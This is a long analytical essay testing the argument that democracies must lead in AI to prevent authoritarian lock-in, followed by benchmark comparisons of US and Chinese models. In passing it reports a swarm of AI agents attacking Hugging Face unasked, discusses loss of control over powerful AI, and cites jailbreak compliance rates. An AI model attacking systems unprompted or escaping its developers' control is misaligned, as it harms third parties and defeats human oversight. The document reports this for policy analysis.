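# The case that democracies must lead in AI to prevent authoritarian lock-in, examined premise by premise

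## The argument and its premises

States are competing over artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. Many people in AI policy think democracies must stay ahead, because they fear that an autocracy that reached very powerful AI first could make its rule permanent at home and then dictate terms to everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the strategy of securing this lead through a coalition of democracies the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, says it is gaining ground in US and allied circles. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

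### Four terms

Powerful AI, a term taken from Amodei, means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Other writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence for systems far beyond any human. The choice of term matters mainly when the question is what the first inventor gains. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whoever invented it, so the claim that the inventor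 gains a decisive advantage is easier to defend for superintelligence.

Lock-in is a political order so durable that no internal or external force is likely to end it for a very long time. Definitions vary in strictness, and *What is lock in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several. One, from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, requires only that some property of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel starts from a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, whose values never change. A single country could meet the first definition, but Riedel's requires some kind of world government. The boldest claims about lock-in rest on thin argument, as at least one of their defenders admits. Holden Karnofsky, who has suggested that AI could produce societies stable for billions of years, calls his own main treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak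 point in "most important century"*. The case for a democratic lead doesn't depend on such long timescales, because a few centuries of unremovable dictatorship would be bad enough.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder override every rival, including rivals with nuclear weapons. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts an advantage as decisive if it is enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the gap between the leader and the rest at the time. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's entry on decisive strategic advantage.

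Finally, a lead is how far one side is ahead, usually measured in months. A country can lead in models, compute (the advanced chips used to train and run AI, and the calculation they perform) or adoption, and it can be ahead in one while behind in another. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier, and describes national programmes that push AI into Chinese factories, hospitals and government offices. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition, acknowledges that faster adoption and cheap exports could outweigh weaker models.

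### Why AI might make lock-in possible

Repression has always depended on soldiers to fire, police to arrest and clerks to read the mail, any of whom can stall, leak, refuse or change sides. Amodei argues that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, since people often have limits to how cruel they will be, and that powerful AI would remove that limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the result in *Situational Awareness* (2024): millions of robotic police under one leader's sole command, and loyal AI systems that assess each citizen for signs of dissent. He writes that past dictatorships were never permanent, but that superintelligence could remove basically every historical threat to a dictator's rule, including coups and popular revolts. Amodei also describes personalised propaganda from AI agents that get to know a person over years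 and shape their opinions. Nobody has yet seen these mechanisms at full strength.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. An autocracy could be the first to build powerful AI.
2. Whoever is first gains a decisive advantage over every rival.
3. An autocracy in that position would entrench its repression at home, to the point of lock-in.
4. It would also impose its terms on other countries.
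5. A democracy in the same position would behave differently, and better.

Proponents conclude that democracies must get there first. That does not follow yet. The step from the premises to the conclusion needs three more claims, which usually go unstated:

- Seeking the lead really lowers the chance that an autocracy wins.
- The winner controls its own AI.
- No better alternative exists.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 each assume the earlier ones are true. If no autocracy can be first in AI, it does not matter what one would do with the lead. If the lead brings no decisive advantage, other states can still resist an autocracy that holds it, and Premise 4 is much weaker.

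Premise 3 depends on this chain less than it seems to. A regime that wants to replace its police with machines needs powerful AI, but it doesn't obviously need to get it first. Amodei concedes the point when he imagines several powers with powerful AI, none able to overpower the others, each repressing its own population as the rival blocs do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This makes the fear of repression more serious but weakens its link to the conclusion, because an autocracy that came second could entrench itself too, and a democratic victory would not stop it unless the victor then intervened. Amodei wants a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Once an American win was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, which together may be most of what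 the regime needs to lock in its rule at home.

The global totalitarian dictatorship that Amodei warns of requires both Premise 3 and Premise 4. If only Premise 3 holds, the tragedy is confined to one or several countries, and the rest of the world stays free. If only Premise 4 holds, a conqueror's regime can still fall to a coup or a revolt, as earlier empires did.

Premise 5 compares two outcomes, so it is false if a democratic winner turns out as badly as an autocratic one, even if every fear about autocracies is correct or too mild. The mechanism behind Premise 3 gives some reason to worry about this, because an elected government with robotic police no longer needs willing officers either. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of worrying actors, after the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that because AI tools need so few operators, they may bypass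 the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence services from being used against a country's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman go further and expect a successful American superintelligence project to give its controllers so much domestic power that it is probably incompatible with checks and balances, especially if the government builds it quickly and in secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a case for racing based on national self-interest from a moral case. An American official who cares only about American security doesn't need Premise 5, or Premise 3, since a hostile state with a decisive advantage is a threat however it treats its own citizens. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta has no such stake in an American victory. To persuade them, a proponent has to show that the world does much better under a democratic winner, which requires Premise 5 in full.

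### The unstated premises

Trying to win the race may not make the other side less likely to win. Aschenbrenner himself warns that American laboratories guard their secrets so poorly that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, and then run ahead with less caution. As long as that is true, American advances can also help China. An American push could also change what China does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, an all-out American effort could help to create the competitor that Premise 1 describes.

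The claim that the winner controls its own AI is in tension with Premise 2. Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion by accepting the racing case's assumptions and working out what follows from them. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control. And the first builder's lead would be decisive only if capabilities advanced very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep rough parity through their own projects. There are theoretical reasons to fear loss of control most during such a rapid advance. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that loss is, but they show that the assumption that makes winning so valuable also increases the danger of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues ends its developers did not intend.

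The case against alternatives is mostly directed at treaties. Aschenbrenner thinks that where a few months' lead could be decisive, each party to an agreement has an enormous incentive to break it with a secret crash programme. Tegmark describes a blunter version of the reasoning, in which people assume that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own side had better build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the racing view, model it as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman dispute the payoffs. They argue that if a race risks war and loss of control, an informed state would rather hold back so long as it can trust its rival to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, in which the practical problem is verification. Doubts about controlling AI therefore weaken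 this premise too, because the worse the prospects for control, the better even an imperfect treaty looks by comparison.

### A strong version and a weak one

The claim that the leader in AI will have the upper hand can mean two very different things. In the strong version, the leader can conquer or disarm everyone else. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and suffered 292 deaths. He believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because AI systems doing research would compress decades of military progress into that time. He thinks this advantage would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an outcome is possible only if the gain in military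 capability is rapid or discontinuous and undermines the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

In the weak version of the argument, the leader shapes rules, norms and markets. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage". It describes two possible futures, neither of which involves conquest. In the one it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, much of the world economy runs on them, and the United States has more leverage over China on trade and AI governance. In the one it fears, cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer markets and give China influence there, while Chinese cyber forces gain further access to critical infrastructure.

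The weak version is easier to believe but supports fewer conclusions. Premise 4 now concerns only influence, which other states can resist, rather than domination. Premise 3 still holds almost in full, since a regime can repress its own people without being able to defeat the American navy. Global lock-in is mostly no longer part of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count the competition as a race if no decisive advantage is available, because it has no goal and because the losers can avoid domination by acting together and may eventually catch up.

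The two versions might be linked by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A modest lead might then compound until no rival could catch up. Amodei relies on this when he warns of a "runaway advantage". But this is an empirical claim, and without it, evidence that the leading country sets technical standards or wins export markets does not show that second place means subjugation.

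### Three conclusions that people run together

"Democracies must lead" can be a statement about position, about policy towards rivals, or about pace.

The conclusion can be read as a claim about position, that democracies should be ahead. This claim depends on all five premises, though their weak versions are enough to support a mild preference, and on the premise that the winner controls its AI. It doesn't imply anything about how fast anyone should go, because a lead can persist while both sides slow down. Aschenbrenner, despite his urgency, values a lead partly because it would allow a delay. A country two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems are safe, which a country only two months ahead could not do.

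Denial is a further step, whose conclusion is that democracies should widen the lead by keeping chips and models from their rivals. The proposed measures are export controls, limits on the use of foreign data centres, and action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities cheaply). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The argument for denial depends on the premises for being ahead, plus a specific form of the first unstated premise, that the measures slow the rival more than they spur its own chip industry or provoke it into a larger effort. It does not depend on the strong version, and it does not require democracies to hurry. Denial also bears on Premise 3 more directly than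 being first does, because it delays the autocracy in getting powerful AI, whereas a democracy that is merely first leaves the autocracy free to build its own a year later.

The conclusion about pace, that democracies should develop AI as fast as possible, is the most demanding. It follows only if Premise 2 holds in its strong version, since without a threshold to cross it is hard to see why each month gained would justify extra danger. The rival must also be close enough for a democracy's own speed to decide the outcome. All three unstated premises must hold under time pressure, which is hardest for the premise about control. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this conclusion from the established American aim of a general technological advantage over China, which they think need not include a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two arguments for speed that have nothing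 to do with autocracy: the benefits of AI would arrive sooner, and safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Both would apply even if every country were a democracy, so neither can strengthen the argument from lock-in.

Someone can consistently accept the first two conclusions and reject the third, and the proponents themselves give a reason to do so. Anthropic expects neck-and-neck competition to push companies into releasing models without prudent safety measures, and Aschenbrenner thinks the risks are greatest in a tight race. By their reasoning, a secure lead is valuable in part because it permits pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A democracy that sped up every time its lead grew would lose that benefit.

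## What the proponents' texts argue and what they assert

The public case for a democratic lead comes mostly from a handful of essays by people who run AI companies or used to work at one. Aschenbrenner's chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", in *Situational Awareness*, came out in June 2024. A month later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked in the Washington Post who will control the future of AI. Amodei proposed the entente strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He returned to the subject in January 2025, in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026, and Amodei followed it with two essays on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). None of these texts is peer-reviewed research or is presented as such.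 They support some premises with evidence and others with a plausible mechanism, and they assert a few without support.

### Decisive advantage, from 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim and argues for it in the most detail. Beyond the Gulf War comparison, he describes in *Situational Awareness* how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces behind enemy lines, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI progress became explosive, he thinks a lead of mere months could be enough. He is reasoning from one war and a list of weapons that nobody has built. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but still concludes that it would be no contest. He also passes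 quickly over how a lead in AI would become military power. The 1991 coalition already had its weapons and trained crews, while a country two years ahead in AI would still have to turn its designs into an arsenal as a nuclear-armed rival watched.

Altman argued much less. He described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian regimes use it to cement their power, with no third option. For Premise 2 he relied on Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He predicted that authoritarian regimes leading in AI would spy on their own citizens in new ways, build cyberweapons to use against other countries and force companies to hand over user data. An op-ed has little room for evidence, and Altman spent much of his on recommendations about security, infrastructure, export rules and international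 norms.

Amodei turned the idea into a strategy, the entente, in which the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, somewhat as the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s. Isolated adversaries would eventually do better by taking the same deal than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies had the upper hand. He called the plan his current guess and expected it to be very difficult. He saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, which is why he wanted democracies to take the lead deliberately.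 He didn't explain how a temporary advantage would become a durable one. An eternal 1991 would also be a kind of lock-in, with different people in power, and whether that is reassuring depends almost entirely on Premise 5.

Three months later, DeepSeek came close to matching the best American models, at least in some respects, at lower cost. Amodei argued that this made chip export controls more important. He reasoned that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. If China could, both sides would have them, and he doubted that parity would be stable, because China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. He treated a durable advantage only as a possibility that would depend on recursive self-improvement.

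In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that nuclear deterrence may not hold against powerful AI, which might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible but says the stakes are too high to rely on that. Aschenbrenner thinks a decisive advantage is likely, while Amodei's argument here requires only that nobody can rule one out. That claim is easier to defend but supports less, because a possibility this serious is a good reason to keep advanced chips from a rival but a weaker reason to accept other large risks.

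By May 2026, Anthropic's own account no longer includes conquest. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months chiefly to give democracies time to set rules and norms. Dean Ball worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose title begins with "Winning the Race", but he shares Anthropic's objection that a race needs a finish line. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he writes that nobody knows where the United States and China are heading, although arriving first is probably worth something.

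*2028* still makes parts of the older claim, though. Anthropic writes that a regime could field a new military capability within weeks of a new model, and that a lead in AI would grow into a lead across the technologies that national security depends on. Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities by itself and chains them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. In June Amodei wrote that Mythos proved beyond doubt that AI models now matter strategically to nations, and it probably does prove that. But an American company built such a model first, and the gain that Anthropic reports is a head start on defence, which is far less than the ability to override a rival. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more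 security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Amodei returned to the strong version in his September essay, four months after *2028*. He agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, and added that projects linked to the Party would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, a writer on AI and education, quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and calls the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He points out that somebody has to design those drones, find the minerals, build the factories, organise the units and move everything to the theatre of war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* contains a similar complaint, that American policy came to rest on the fear of "unspecified advantages" for China. So the proponents haven't steadily retreated from decisive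 advantage. Anthropic asks for policies that need only the weak version, but its chief executive still appeals to the strong one when he explains why democracies can't stop. Only Aschenbrenner's earlier work argues the strong version at length.

### Evidence about China, hopes about democracies

Premise 1 gets the most evidence, but the case for it has changed. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He wrote that China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and that within a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Anthropic now argues nearly the reverse about chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and says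 that Chinese laboratories stay close through smuggled chips, rented time in foreign data centres, and distillation. If Anthropic is right, Premise 1 depends heavily on American policy, because an autocracy would reach the front mainly if Washington left those loopholes open. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic can show how hard China will try. Aschenbrenner had not yet seen an all-out Chinese effort when he wrote, but he thought it prudent to assume one.

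On Premise 3, the proponents show that the Party wants to control its citizens and already uses AI to do it. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. The proponents have no evidence that powerful AI would make such a regime permanent. They argue that it would because obedient machines could replace human enforcers. Aschenbrenner's list of Chinese methods includes large numbers of citizens who inform on others, so the present system still needs many people.

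On Premise 4, he admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He bases his case on the Party's record, which includes the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan. That record gives China's neighbours good reason to worry, but he doesn't discuss whether Beijing would also dictate terms to a distant country such as Brazil.

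Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy partly for its better values, but also because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer democracy in general. But he also thinks that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard not to use it to crush opposition, and his only answer to that temptation is the hope that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the people who framed their constitution.

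In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for Premise 5, that a democratic winner would behave better, on the condition that it first adopts new limits on its own use of AI. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and would otherwise let them use it for defence in any way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He says the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the constitution, and AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He would therefore support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. Four months later, Anthropic left this condition out of *2028*, which simply describes the leading American systems as reflecting democratic values.

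The table grades six of the texts. "Evidence" means the author cites facts a reader could check, and "reasoning" means the author gives a mechanism or an analogy. The table omits the two essays on slowing down because Amodei builds on the case in them and restates only parts of it.

| Text | 1. Autocracy could be first | 2. Decisive advantage | 3. Entrenchment at home | 4. Terms abroad | 5. Democracy behaves better |
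|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Evidence | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, from the Party's record | Assertion |
| Altman, Washington Post (July 2024) | Assertion | Assertion | Assertion | Assertion | Assertion |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Assertion | Assertion | Reasoning | Assertion | Assertion |
| Amodei on DeepSeek (January 2025) | Evidence | Reasoning | Assertion | Assertion | Missing |
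| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Assertion | Reasoning | Reasoning | Assertion | Reasoning, if new limits come first |
| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | Evidence | Reasoning, weak version | Evidence for today, reasoning for the future | Reasoning, weak version | Assertion |

Nobody can have direct evidence yet of what powerful AI does to a war or to a government. But the proponents mostly don't cite the indirect evidence that is available, such as military studies for Premise 2 or democracies' record on surveillance for Premise 5.

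### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He had come to this view because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

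In 2024, Amodei used the argument about China as a reason for democracies to scale up quickly. In September 2026, he used it to limit how far they may slow down. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks development within democracies can slow only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over Chinese projects. Amodei had already expressed this idea in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after the DeepSeek essay, using the same figures as Aschenbrenner: six months for safety out of a two-year lead.

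A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown. Amodei wants strict export controls and better protection of finished models against theft. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He also wants agreements with China, which earlier versions of the case had little room for. Kumari lists several he considers, from bans on particular dangerous uses to joint limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Any such deal would need strong verification, or terms so narrow that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. Amodei thinks a general slowdown by treaty would be much harder, because the temptation to defect could be enormous. Beijing accused him of fearmongering, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

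In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned to American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows.

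Amodei's position also depends on the unstated premise that the winner controls its own AI. In the September essay, he writes that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Yet he wrote the essay because an American company's agents had run out of control, and he acknowledges similar though less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard similarly objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, but imagines the same systems as obedient instruments of states when he discusses China.

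Some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern openness and misuse, and don't show that an American laboratory would keep control of a much stronger system. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts with little argument that careful building will be enough.

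### Two scenarios or many

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist known for his view that new technologies spread slowly through economies, calls the two scenarios in *2028* a false choice. The way Anthropic constructs them makes his objection easy to understand. In the good scenario, American policymakers follow the company's recommendations, and models, adoption, exports, cyber defence and civil liberties all go well. In the bad one, they leave the loopholes open and nearly everything goes badly.

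Outcomes can be mixed. China could fall 18 months behind in models and still sell cheap systems across Africa and Asia, or the gap could stay narrow while the two governments agree on safety tests. The current situation is already somewhat mixed. Kumari cites reports that American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks, while Chinese open models made up 41% of last year's downloads from Hugging Face.

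The bad scenario is also oddly close to the present. In it, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Anthropic estimates today's gap at several months or more. (The company's introduction describes a worse case, with China "even overtaking America", but the scenario doesn't go that far.) If the gap has barely moved, 2028 is frightening because the models have become far more powerful and China has put them to use faster.

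Anthropic can fairly answer that it calls both scenarios hypothetical and uses them to illustrate what policy can change, so they needn't cover every case. If tighter controls make a longer lead more likely, and a longer lead is good, the recommendation holds no matter how many outcomes lie between the two scenarios. Altman can't give this answer as easily, because he wrote that there is no third option.

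But Anthropic also claims that decisions made in 2026 will determine the future of transformative AI, which requires outcomes between its two scenarios to be unstable. It argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI models that do research themselves speed up the cycle. A clear lead also attracts allies, customers and scientists. If advantages compound in this way, countries will drift towards one scenario or the other, and the choice between them is real. If they don't, an intermediate outcome could last for years, and a missed opportunity in 2026 would matter much less than Anthropic fears. Anthropic describes how advantages could compound but doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

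### The companies' interest in the argument

The main proponents have money at stake. Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI, and Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on it. The policies Anthropic asks governments for in *2028* would also help its own business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation protects its models from cheap imitation, and official support for American AI exports enlarges its market.

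Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, questions the timing of a slowdown in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown agreed while Anthropic leads would suit the company. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". More broadly, Karpf asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself.

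The newsletter Transformer has reported on AI companies' use of the race argument in lobbying, where it can serve as a reason not to regulate them. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI told the White House that the race with China would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Opponents of AI legislation say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that they are "absolutely correct". He then proposed export controls as a way to make room for caution, but a lobbyist can quote his agreement and leave out the proposal.

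However, some of what Anthropic does costs it money. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to refuse service to firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

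The argument that America must win the AI race doesn't always favour the same business. Some people defend chip sales to China on the grounds that spreading American technology helps America win. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. A chipmaker and Anthropic can both appeal to winning while asking the government for opposite things. That makes "we must win" a poor guide to policy, but also hard to dismiss as one industry's talking point.

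A motive for making an argument doesn't refute it. If Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, that is true no matter who profits from the comparison. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions the reading of Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy, but takes Amodei at his word, since Romero can look for weaknesses in the message without rejecting it. Bauschard doubts most of Amodei's reasoning about China but still accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

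The motive matters more where a reader has to take the company's word. Outsiders have some corroboration on distillation. Three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of it in a September 2026 advisory, although China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, KPBS reports. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether American laboratories are preventing the alignment risks that Amodei attributes to their Chinese rivals. Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators who have access similar to its own employees', and their published findings will be better evidence on this point than anything in the essays.

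## Measurements of whether an autocracy could be first

Premise 1 is about the future, but researchers can measure where the competitors stand now. They compare models by testing them, compute by counting chips, and adoption by counting users, firms or revenue. Nearly all of this work compares the United States with China. China's models are roughly half a year behind, and the United States has more than ten times as much compute. China's position in adoption depends on which measure researchers use.

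### The gap in models

The best Chinese models are six or seven months behind the best American ones, according to the latest estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research institute Epoch AI found this gap between GLM 5.3, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese laboratories have lost some of their access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

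A lag in months can sound more precise than it is. To calculate one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, assigns each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit the test results, then identifies an earlier American model with the same capability. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1260. That difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

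The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put the model only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some private so that developers could not train on them. Chinese companies don't seem unusual in overstating their models' performance, though. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of 447 models, found that developers report scores about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

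The measured gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber tasks. The table shows some of the scores behind that judgement, in per cent. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
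|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

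China appears to have caught up in mathematics, but on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the American models.

Headlines about a vanished American lead are largely based on differences in benchmark scores, and when the leading models have similar scores, a small difference can represent many months of work. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026) reports, quoting Stanford's AI Index, that the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

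The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI caused the most alarm when it announced Kimi K3 in July. The model beat the best American models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the AI race as reset overnight. Moonshot's own claims were more modest. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the company's 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after the announcement, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in in 41 attempts,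 while the leading models did so 20 times on average. The institutes ran only a few tests and call the results preliminary, but differences this large are unlikely to disappear with more testing.

### Open models and national ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a smaller gap, but between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concludes from these results that the best open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through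 most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that range in the network attacks, falling short of a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

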